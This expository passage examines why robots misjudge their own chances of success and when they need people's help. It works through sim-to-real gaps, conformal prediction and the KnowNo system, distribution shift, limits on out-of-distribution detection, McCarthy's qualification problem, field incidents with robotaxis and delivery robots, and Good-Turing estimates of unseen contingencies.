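Moving from a simulator to a physical robot is also a change of place. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports how the developers of Robots' Last Exam, a test based on real jobs, compared the two. They ran the same control program, written by GPT-6 Astra, in the simulator and on a real two-armed robot, with three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. The real robot succeeded in 85.6% of its runs, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. The developers had closely matched the dimensions, cameras and grippers, so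 a robot that forecasts its success from a cruder simulator may well overestimate it by more.

### A new object or task

A joint research team of the Chinese company SenseTime tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight physical robots. In simulation, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model succeeded more than 95% of the time on the LIBERO family of tasks and on SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark. On physical robots, the results depended heavily on the task:

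| Task on physical robots | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one of the robot arms) | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching (one of the mobile robots) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

The model also had less help and less time on the physical robots, so the 11 failures do not isolate the effect of leaving the simulator. In simulation, it had studied demonstrations of most of the tasks, and on most benchmarks it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On the physical robots, it had only instructions and technical details written by a person, with no demonstrations and usually a 60-minute limit. Even so, it picked and placed rigid objects about as well as in simulation, so the type of task seems to matter more than the change to real hardware.

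Demonstrations and extra steps both raise the success rates from which a robot might forecast. On four SIMPLE tasks, demonstrations raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of difficult two-armed tasks, extra steps roughly tripled the success rate. But the model did worst on the one group of RoboDojo tasks that had no demonstrations, although it had studied the other four groups. Safety rules, mechanical limits and time limits also prevent a physical robot from retrying as freely as a simulated one. A model will therefore overestimate its success on a new chore if it forecasts from demonstrated tasks that it could retry without limit in simulation.

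Estimates may not carry over from one robot to another either. When GPT-6 Astra tried to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, the mouth of the vase was out of the wrist camera's view, and the flower fell beside it. With a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth, and the flower went in.

On an unfamiliar task, the model can also misjudge whether it has succeeded. In a simulated task with mugs and pegs, the model treated the overlap between a mug's handle and a peg in the camera image as evidence that the mug was hanging. It had not checked that the peg passed through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table.

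### A new combination of known skills

In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language-action model that succeeded on 80% of RoboCasa365's single-skill tasks. When a planner chained these skills into 20 longer tasks that require moving around the kitchen, the robot succeeded in 19 of 100 attempts.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps predicts much of this drop, if the robot gets only one try at each step. Five independent steps at 80% each would all succeed 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The tasks had between 2 and 15 subtasks, and if all these lengths were equally common, the average predicted success rate would be about 22%. However, the planner could try again after an error. One retry at the same odds raises the success rate per step to 96%, and a task with 15 steps should then succeed 54% of the time. Either the retries often failed for the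 same reason as the first attempt, or much of the trouble came from something other than the individual skills.

The diagnosis by Wang, Li and colleagues supports both explanations. They traced each of the 81 failures to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. In 17 cases, the planner selected the wrong subtask or lost track of its progress. In 21, the robot failed to reach the right place or stopped where its arm could not work properly. A robot parked too far from the counter, for example, will miss the cup on every attempt. The other 43 failures occurred in the manipulation itself.

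The researchers then left the vision-language-action model unchanged and added task summaries from demonstration videos, a visual memory, a check that the arm could reach its target, and small corrections to the gripper's position. Success rose from 19% to 47%, and on two real tasks it rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 13 of 20. A robot that forecasts its success at a chore by multiplying the success rates of its skills, like the Nao in the earlier example, should therefore also account for the decisions and movements between those skills.

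Robots' Last Exam found a similar gap in jobs such as making milk tea and coffee. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 48.75% of 80 single subtasks but only 2 of 16 complete workflows, even with two free-floating grippers instead of a robot body. With a simulated robot body, none of the nine models completed a workflow. According to Sina Tech, the gap arises because the developers prepared a correct starting state for each single subtask, while each later step of a workflow starts from whatever the model left behind, such as loosely packed coffee.

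That is plausible, but the figures don't show it. If the 80 subtasks come from the 16 workflows, each workflow has five on average, and five independent steps with a 48.75% success rate would all succeed about 3% of the time. The observed rate of two out of 16, or 12.5%, is higher, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

### Conformal prediction

Given these drops, an owner would like a guarantee as well as an estimate. Conformal prediction, which many failure detectors use to set their thresholds, provides such a guarantee under a single assumption. Suppose a robot predicts how long each load of dishes will take, and the owner wants a finishing time that is right for 90% of loads.

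1. Take 99 past loads, called the calibration set, and record how many minutes longer each one took than the robot had predicted.
2. Sort the 99 overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Find the 90th smallest. Say it is 12 minutes.
4. For the next load, promise to finish within the predicted time plus 12 minutes.

If nothing distinguishes the next load from the previous 99, its overrun is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 overruns are sorted by size. It is among the 90 smallest exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99, so the robot's promise holds with a probability of 90%.

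*SentryVLA* (2026) states the general rule. With n calibration tasks and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the score with this rank, rounded up to a whole number:

rank = (n + 1) × (1 − ε)

If the rank is larger than n, there is no finite threshold. For example, eight loads are too few for a 90% guarantee because the rank would be 9. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 loads.

If the robot's predictions are poor, the 90th smallest overrun might be 50 minutes instead of 12, which would make the promise less useful but just as reliable. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With any particular set of 99 loads, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three points.

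### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot controlled by a language model should ask a person for help. In its system, KnowNo, the model generates four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each. The score for a calibration task is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

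If the threshold is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks. In one of the researchers' examples, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal one 40%, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 85% and 10%, the robot takes the plastic bowl. As long as the person answers correctly, the plan can go wrong only if the robot excluded the correct option, and conformal prediction limits how often that happens.

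For a task with several steps, the program uses the score from the step where it was least confident in the correct answer. Each task then contributes one score, and the guarantee covers the whole plan. The researchers calibrated with 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for the longer tasks. They chose a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

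The table compares KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. The researchers tuned that rule to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Test on physical robots | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
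| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, and the robot asked questions less often than it did with the simpler rule. But it asked at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting trials, so a person had to stay nearby. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of steps and assumes that the robot can carry them out. That assumption fails when, for example, the robot can't get a plug into its socket.

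With a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. Later work has therefore tried to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports meeting the target success rate with far fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the language model to leave only one option above the threshold. They used a small model in a simulated grid world, with a target of 95%. Before training, the model needed help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and their method reduced it to 9.7%. Both produced correct plans in 98.7% of tasks.

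### Why the guarantee lapses in a new kitchen

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the tasks carries no information. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. In the example above, exchangeability makes the new overrun equally likely to have any rank. Ninety-nine loads in old kitchens followed by one in a new kitchen are not exchangeable. If the new kitchen is harder, the last overrun will tend to be among the largest, and the robot will break its promise more than 10% of the time.

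In a new setting, a robot's error margins can miss the true value far more often than intended. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tested networks that estimate a satellite's position and orientation from an image. The researchers used 1,000 synthetic images to set error margins that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On new synthetic images, the margins did so 87.7% to 91.4% of the time. On real images of a model satellite, one network's margins contained the true orientation only 21% to 27% of the time in one kind of lighting and 9% to 13% in another. More varied training images raised these figures to 33–38% and 13–15%. Adapting the network to the real images reduced its errors, but the margins still contained the true orientation at most 40% of the time. A robot can therefore improve at a task in a new setting while its uncertainty estimates remain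 badly wrong.

The guarantee can lapse even when the place stays the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators as other causes. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that successive moments of one run also depend on each other. A threshold calibrated on single moments therefore guarantees little about a whole task.

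The robot's own learning can also cause a shift. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an unchanged AI model to judge whether a robot had succeeded while the robot's policy improved from 66.8% to 97.0% success. One type of failure, which they call a hover, became rarer, but the remaining hovers looked more like successes. The share of hovers that the judge wrongly accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%, so its old error rate no longer applied. The owner was still better off, because accepted hovers fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all runs.

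A model can still perform well when its guarantee no longer holds. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros also tested their trained model on 80 tasks in a different grid world, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars instead of keys, balls and boxes. They kept the old threshold, and 98.1% of the plans were correct. However, the new world was smaller, and the model needed help at only 6% of steps instead of 9.7%, so the new tasks may have been easier, which nobody could have known from the calibration data.

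### Coverage on average and in each situation

Even without a shift, a robot can meet its promised 90% on average and still do poorly in particular situations. Suppose it finishes by the time it promised for 78 of 80 loads in good light and 12 of 20 in dim light. That is 90 of 100 overall, but in a kitchen that is always dim, it would be on time for only 60% of loads.

The satellite networks had a milder form of this problem. On synthetic images, where the average was close to 90%, the margins for orientation contained the true value only 86.0% of the time at one end of the range of distances and 81.8% at the other. They were wider than necessary at distances in between.

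A separate threshold for each kind of light would solve the problem in the dishwashing example. But each threshold needs its own calibration tasks, and someone has to know in advance that light matters.

### Repairing the guarantee

Statisticians have developed two main fixes, reweighting and online adjustment. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) cites the papers that gave them their usual names, *Conformal prediction under covariate shift* for reweighting and *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift* for online adjustment.

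Reweighting gives more influence to the calibration tasks that resemble the new setting. In the example at the start of this section, 10% of old loads and 80% of new ones are in dim light, so each old load in dim light gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each old load in good light gets 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The program then chooses the threshold by total weight instead of by the number of loads.

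Reweighting requires a good estimate of how common each situation is in the new home, which the robot could get from images without knowing how any task turned out. It also requires each situation to lead to the same results as before, so it cannot correct for the locking rack. If the robot has never worked in dim light, it has no results from dim light to reweight. Even in the example, about ten of the 99 old loads carry 80% of the weight, so the threshold depends mostly on those ten.

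Online adjustment changes the threshold after every task. The program starts with the permitted error rate ε and updates it as follows, where "miss" is 1 if the last promise failed and 0 if it held:

new error rate = old error rate + step size × (ε − miss)

With ε at 10% and a step size of 0.02, each broken promise lowers the working error rate by 1.8 points, which makes the robot more cautious. Each kept promise raises the rate by 0.2 points. Nine kept promises therefore cancel out one broken one, so over a long period the robot breaks about one promise in ten, even if conditions keep changing.

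This method needs no assumptions about the new kitchen, but it needs the true outcome of every task. If the robot reports its own outcomes, each failure it wrongly reports as a success makes it less cautious. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it offers little protection during the first days in a new home, when the robot has the least information about it.

Other fixes require engineers to anticipate the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* deals with robots that change their behaviour in response to new thresholds and so alter the conditions under which the thresholds were valid. It widens the safety margins to allow for that change, which works if someone can limit how large the change will be. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered runs to a failure detector's training and calibration data and finds that this can improve detection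 under shift, though engineers still have to decide what to alter.

The most direct fix is to recalibrate in the new setting, as Huang and colleagues did with labelled runs from each changed version of LIBERO. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine loads in the new kitchen. With only nine, the threshold is the largest of the nine overruns.

### What a series of successes can prove

A robot that has not failed so far may still have a fairly high failure rate. If its true failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. After 300 independent trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. In general, after a large number n of such trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

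At one load a day, 300 trials take ten months, and a failure rate of 1% would still mean three or four failed loads a year. To show that the robot breaks something less than once in 10,000 loads, its maker would need about 30,000 loads without a breakage. A fleet of robots could complete these quickly, but the result would apply only to the mix of homes in which the fleet worked. It would also stop applying if the maker changed the robots' policy.

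The same arithmetic applies to failures. After 11 failed attempts to insert a plug, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on such attempts could still be as high as 24%.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A robot could avoid many of these problems if it could tell when its surroundings were unfamiliar and then ask for help. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can learn to recognize unfamiliar data in general. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets ever closer to the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

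One impossibility result for detecting unfamiliar inputs applies when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. If the same image can come from an old kitchen or a new one, a detector has to give the same answer in both cases, and the familiar examples don't show which mistake will be more common.

Detection can also be impossible when familiar and new inputs never overlap. Suppose a robot has seen only white and steel racks and now encounters a black one. Black racks may be a rare part of the familiar world that has not come up yet, or they may belong to a new kind of dishwasher. The training images are the same in both cases, so the robot cannot use them to tell which is true. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the proof to detectors of any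 complexity, even when the number of examples needed is allowed to differ from case to case.

Both papers also show when detection is possible. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, it is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a fixed distance apart, or if the two groups do not overlap and the probabilities within one of them vary smoothly from one input to the next. Fang and colleagues find it learnable for images that differ clearly in content and style. They also show that, for a common type of neural network and groups that do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but even a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 10 to the power of 72,000 possible versions, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

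A household robot should therefore detect that it is in a garden and not a kitchen, but it may miss small differences between kitchens. Detecting them would not be enough to predict failure, since the tests of novelty detectors showed that unfamiliar scenes often cause none. The locking rack is the hardest case because it looks exactly like racks from familiar kitchens, so no detector that relies on images alone can identify it.

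## Why can no robot foresee every intervention it will need?

Engineers could solve the problem of the locking rack by adding such racks to the robot's training. There is an argument, however, that they could never solve every problem of this kind:

1. Designers and robots have finite knowledge and computing power, so every robot relies on assumptions about its task and surroundings.
2. An open environment, such as a home or a street, produces conditions that those assumptions do not cover.
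3. Some of these conditions change the outcome of a task, so that a person has to step in.
4. A robot computes its self-assessment from the same models and data that guide its actions, so the assessment has the same gaps.

Therefore, a robot in an open environment will sometimes need an intervention that it did not foresee early enough to turn the task down or have someone ready to help.

A single unpredicted intervention in ten years would be enough to make this conclusion true, so its practical importance depends on how often such interventions occur. Any particular event could still be foreseen. For example, an engineer who thinks of locking racks can prepare for them.

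### Assumptions and the qualification problem

The first two premises draw on a discussion by Israelsen and colleagues, who start from bounded rationality, the idea that any real decision-maker has limited information, computing power and ability to act. This applies to robots and to the people who design them, so designers consider some of the factors that affect a robot's success and leave out the rest.

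The doughnut truck's designers considered how the truck normally moves and how the motorcycle gang typically behaves, but they may not have considered how unusual weather affects the roadside sensors that locate the gang. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it will matter. The truck can deliver bread or medical supplies as well as it delivers doughnuts, but a late request to save fuel or avoid potholes could make the same trip much harder.

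Israelsen and colleagues argue that a sophisticated robot depends on a huge number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computing power than making the decisions themselves. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter, or all the ways each could fail. The work of checking grows quickly. Cao and colleagues' checkers more than tripled the size of one robot's program and still left some assumptions unchecked.

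Artificial intelligence researchers have for decades called this difficulty the qualification problem. John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Adding many more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

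McCarthy makes the same point with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. An uncooperative solver proposes walking to a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. He objects to the intended solution, first because the boat might leak, and then because a sea monster might swallow it. Nothing in the puzzle excludes these possibilities, and adding a sentence to rule out one leaves the others open.

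McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that nothing can prevent the boat from working except what follows from the facts it has. If no fact implies a leak, it concludes that the boat is usable, and if a leak is later added to its facts, it withdraws the conclusion. A robot can therefore act without checking an endless list of conditions. But its conclusion is a conjecture, and it will be wrong whenever a relevant fact is missing.

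Assigning probabilities does not solve the problem. McCarthy points out that people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they think of bridges and sea monsters, so they can't assign probabilities to them. The planner in the earlier plates example has the same limitation. Its probabilities for moving the plate, leaving it in the sink and breaking it add up to 1, which leaves a probability of zero for everything else, including a rack that won't roll.

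McCarthy argues from examples that a complete list for an ordinary action in the real world would be impractically long. He does not prove that such a list is impossible, and someone could write one for a simple enough world. The argument about robots requires only that the list be impractical in the real world.

### Surprises in the field

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many of its traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had prepared for this by having its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, though they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and the slow responses added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked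 traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that stopped in the street mid-ride with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

The designers had prepared for a dark traffic light, but their preparations did not work when so many lights went dark at once and the cars' requests competed for the same help. Waymo reports that the procedure had worked during smaller power cuts, so experience had given the designers little warning. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, and that freeing them could mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

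Ordinary events can also lead to an intervention. In November 2026, six humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Agibot worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees. People tested them by putting obstacles in their way and shaking a container while a robot was trying to pick up food. During the night, the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, strayed from its route and left the store. It was one of two robots that failed the assessment.

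A full bin is an ordinary event in a cleaner's job, and the designers may well have thought of it, but they presumably did not expect it to send the robot into the street. A robot can therefore fail to predict its own response to a condition that its designers had considered. Serve Robotics described a similar failure after one of its delivery robots repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter in Los Angeles. The company said that a safety system meant to predict people's intentions and give way had instead made the robot obstruct him (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*).

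In hotels, guests have caused trouble that was harder to anticipate. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a drunken wedding guest who put a delivery robot in the lift and took it to his room to show his friends. The robot produced a series of strange error codes, which its remote operators understood only after looking at the video. At another hotel, voice assistants mistook guests' snoring for requests and woke them by starting conversations.

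The longest record comes from Seoul, where Woowa Brothers, which runs the delivery platform Baemin, has operated delivery robots commercially since February 2025. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that the robots now drive more than 7,000 km a month without help, or 99.2% of their total distance. The word "journeys" in the headline is misleading, because the share of deliveries completed without help can be much lower. The remaining 0.8% of the distance is about 56 km a month. If a delivery is a 3 km round trip and a person helps for an average of 20 metres at a time, the robots would need about 2,800 interventions for 2,350 deliveries, an average of more than one per delivery.

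The Seoul robots also show how a reasonable assumption can leave a gap. In the interview *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), the head of the company's robotics laboratory explains that earlier models had a partial blind spot directly behind them. This had caused no serious problem because the robots nearly always drive forwards, but the company has added a rear camera to help prepare for sudden situations that the robots have not met before.

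All these cases support the premise that conditions outside a robot's assumptions can change the outcome of its work. They are weaker evidence about whether robots can foresee the interventions they will need, because none of the companies has published what its robots predicted. Some of the 2,800 hypothetical interventions in Seoul might be predictable, for example at a crossing where the robots always need help.

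### Why the self-assessment has the same gaps

The last premise is easiest to see in a robot that simulates its task. If its model contains no locking racks, none of the simulated runs will include one. The truck that still used the gang's old speed and the wheeled robot that predicted success while driving in circles both failed for this reason. A trained network has no explicit list of conditions, but it also learns from a limited set of runs, as does a probe that reads its activations.

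Gaps in a robot's model are different from chance. Suppose the model correctly puts the success rate for loads at 90%, and nothing the robot could observe would show in advance which loads will fail. The robot can still predict that about 20 of the next 200 will fail, so its owner can plan for them. The model is complete, and further experience will confirm the 90%.

Now suppose that the robot still forecasts 90%, but something missing from its model spoils 15% of the loads that would otherwise have succeeded. The true success rate is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, so on average 47 of the next 200 loads will fail instead of 20. The robot is now wrong about the success rate and still cannot tell which loads will fail. Either chance or gaps in the model would be enough to prevent perfect foresight. A robot's forecast can also change the outcome it predicts.

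### More data, larger models and simulation

Companies can use each intervention to improve their robots, which should gradually close the gaps. In Seoul, remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, and the robots' data keep their maps up to date with construction work. Rojas reports that Serve Robotics replaced its hand-written navigation rules with a single learned model, and that supervisors' interventions fell by a third in early use.

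But progress slows when many problems remain and each is rare. Suppose 1,000 different things can go wrong, each in one task out of a million, and a robot can handle each of them after meeting it once. At first, they affect one task in 1,000. After 10,000 tasks, the robot has met about ten of them, so it has removed only 1% of the risk. After a million tasks, it still has not met about 370 of them, so about one task in 2,700 still involves a problem that is new to it.

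Large language models are a more serious challenge to the premise about finite knowledge. McCarthy's programs had only the facts somebody had written down for them, whereas a modern model has learned from descriptions of power cuts, drunken wedding guests and probably locking dishwasher racks. If someone asks it what could go wrong with a rowboat, it can keep adding conditions for as long as they like. Fewer and fewer contingencies are completely absent from such models' training data.

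However, the robot also has to consider the right possibility at the right moment. If it thought of 1,000 things that might go wrong with the dishes and took one second to check each, it would need about 17 minutes before it touched a plate. It has to ignore most of them, and its choice of what to ignore is another assumption. The models in *EmbodiedMonitor* had broad general knowledge, yet before their first action they typically predicted that they would meet nearly all the requirements. Larger models therefore weaken the part of the argument that depends on missing knowledge, but a robot with limited computing time still has to rely on assumptions.

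Simulation lets engineers test robots on rare events without waiting for them to happen. If an event happens on one delivery in 100,000, a simulator can produce it a thousand times in an afternoon. 류 (2026) reports in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증* that Woowa Brothers tests its robots on virtual roads before they go outside, which has shortened outdoor testing by 40%.

A simulator can also create situations that nobody listed, by combining familiar conditions. Suppose it contains 30 conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, a blocked pavement and a weak radio signal. These can combine in more than a billion ways, and a single computer testing one combination per second would need 34 years to try them all. Testing every combination of three conditions takes only about 32,000 cases. This reduces the number of surprises, because many failures probably require only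 two or three conditions to coincide.

A simulator cannot produce a condition that its builders left out. A simulation of one Waymo car at one dark traffic light would have shown the car crossing correctly. To reproduce the traffic jam, the engineers would have had to simulate many cars, the people who answer the cars' requests, and the time each answer takes. Simulation is therefore a good way to find unexpected combinations of known conditions, but it does not refute the premise that open environments also contain unknown ones.

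### Closed settings

In a factory, engineers can make their assumptions true by keeping the lighting constant, delivering every part in the same position and putting a fence around the robot. *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports that the Agibot G2, the model that later worked in the Shanghai store, achieved a success rate close to 100% during a six-day live broadcast from a real factory. In *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, the business adviser Neely (2026) mentions another factory test, in which two humanoids from the Chinese company Xiaomi sorted parts for eight hours with no reported malfunctions.

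These results are consistent with the argument, because its second premise concerns open environments. They also show that people can avoid much of the problem by choosing where a robot works. The same kind of robot worked in the factory and the store, so the contrast between them suggests that the environment affects performance, although the tasks also differed. The Xiaomi result is harder to use as evidence because the company did not disclose how many parts the robots sorted. Even 1,000 parts without a malfunction would be consistent with a malfunction rate of up to about 0.3%.

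Settings are also closed only to a degree. Even in a fenced-off work area, grippers wear out and suppliers change their packaging. Companies also tend to expand a successful robot's use beyond the conditions in which it succeeded. The Seoul robots' delivery radius has grown from 1.5 to about 2.5 km, almost tripling the area, and the company is now exploring deliveries by lift to individual front doors. Closing a household robot's environment would require rebuilding the owner's kitchen.

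### A separate monitor

A robot's self-assessment has the same gaps as its policy if both come from the same models and data. Engineers can reduce this overlap by adding a second monitor with different sensors and training. For example, a ceiling camera may reveal an obstacle that the robot's own camera cannot see.

A monitor can detect a problem by its effects without knowing the cause. A boundary alarm at the door of the Shanghai store could have stopped the cleaning robot before it left. Its designer would not have needed to anticipate full rubbish bins, and the same alarm would work if a robot left because of a faulty map or a mischievous customer. The hotel robot's operators could tell from its error codes that something was wrong, even though none of the codes was written for kidnapping.

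The fourth premise fails as stated under this objection, because a monitor need not have the same gaps as the policy. But the monitor has gaps of its own, and some will usually overlap with the policy's. Suppose that conditions missing from the robot's model spoil 2% of its tasks. A second monitor that catches 80% of these cases would miss problems in 0.4% of tasks. If the same engineers designed both systems and overlooked many of the same things, the monitor might catch only half of the cases and miss problems in 1% of tasks.

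The same conclusion follows from a weaker premise, that no combination of monitors covers every condition that can change the outcome. The boundary alarm also works only once the robot has reached the door. It can keep the robot from getting lost, but a person still has to come and deal with the bin, which the robot did not predict before its shift.

### A robot that always asks for help

A robot could avoid ever being surprised by asking for a person's help with every task, because it would then have predicted each intervention. One can raise this objection as a counterexample to the conclusion without disputing the premises.

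A robot that always predicts it will need help is a technically valid counterexample, but it is of little use. It is no better than Robot A at identifying the tasks that really need help, and it loses the benefit of having a robot. In Seoul, one operator can now supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three at first, because the system gives operators a task only when a robot needs them. If 20 robots needed constant attention, the operator could give each one only three minutes an hour.

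Asking for help also depends on the assumption that an operator will be free to answer, as Waymo found. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. About ten will need it at any moment, and 25 operators will almost always be enough. If a power cut makes 10% of the cars need help at once, 100 cars will share the 25 operators. Each car may have correctly predicted that it would need help without predicting that the help would come late.

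Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its use of driverless cars. After the power cut, it decided to give the cars more information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Asking less often was therefore part of the remedy. The argument's conclusion should be limited to robots that do a useful share of their work without a person, for which it still holds.

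### People cannot foresee everything either

Human cleaners and drivers also work with limited knowledge and rely on assumptions they have never examined. McCarthy argues that people jump to conclusions and that intelligent programs must do so too. If the argument is sound, it applies to people as well as robots, and it would be unfair to reject a robot only because it lacks foresight that nobody has.

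This is correct, and although it refutes none of the premises, it changes what one should infer from them. A comparison between a robot and a person should cover how often each is surprised and what each does next. A human cleaner may not expect a full bin at three in the morning, but will probably empty it or leave a note, and is unlikely to wander out of the shop. The operators who watched the hotel video worked out within moments that a guest had taken the robot, although they had no procedure for it.

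*Communications of the ACM* describes human help as the usual remedy when robots meet surprises. One company in Singapore had a team of 14 remote operators who took over when a customer's robot got stuck. The company expected, but had not measured, a drop in failure rates from about 25% in some cases to 1%. Even so, the example shows how much a robot's reliability in practice can depend on people who respond well to events that neither they nor the robot predicted.

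### Estimating how often surprises will come

A robot cannot list the contingencies that it doesn't know about, but it can estimate how often they will occur. The method comes from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good were trying to break German ciphers made with the Enigma machine. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives the formula, which here becomes:

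chance that the next task brings a new kind of contingency ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tasks

Suppose a robot has done 10,000 tasks, each with at most one contingency, and 40 kinds of contingency appear exactly once in its log. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task brings a new kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, which is about one task in 250. At ten tasks a day, the robot would meet a new kind every 25 days on average. The chance of meeting at least one in the next 1,000 tasks is about 98%.

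We can use the contingencies in the log to estimate the chance that the next task will involve one that is not there. Suppose we remove each task in turn and compare it with the other 9,999. The removed task would have looked new only if it involved a contingency that occurred once in the whole log. This is true of exactly 40 tasks, or 0.4%. If the next task is just like the others, it has almost the same chance of involving a new contingency.

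The estimate has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion as the number of tasks grows, and a larger error due to chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n tasks, whatever the true probabilities are. For 10,000 tasks, that means a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. That worst case arises only when unseen kinds are still very common, which is implausible if just 40 kinds appeared exactly once in the log. If another 15 kinds appeared exactly twice, the standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.24% to 0.56%.

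This is a partial answer to McCarthy's point about probabilities. His rule says that a boat works unless "something" prevents it, which leaves room for obstacles that nobody has named. Good–Turing gives that unnamed "something" a probability, without requiring anyone to list its members. A robot can then include it in its forecast:

chance of success = (chance of nothing new × usual forecast) + (chance of something new × success rate when surprised)

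Suppose the usual forecast is a 95% chance of success, but the robot succeeds in only half of the tasks that bring something new. If the chance of something new is 0.4%, the corrected forecast is 94.8%, which is almost the same. If the chance were 10%, as it might be in an unfamiliar building, the forecast would fall to 90.5%. How much unforeseen interventions matter therefore depends on how often the robot meets something new.

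Companies could make separate estimates for different settings, as in this hypothetical example:

| Setting | Tasks so far | Kinds seen once | Estimated frequency of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory cell | 10,000 | 2 | 1 task in 5,000 |
| Familiar homes | 10,000 | 40 | 1 task in 250 |
| New apartment building | 500 | 30 | 1 task in 17 |

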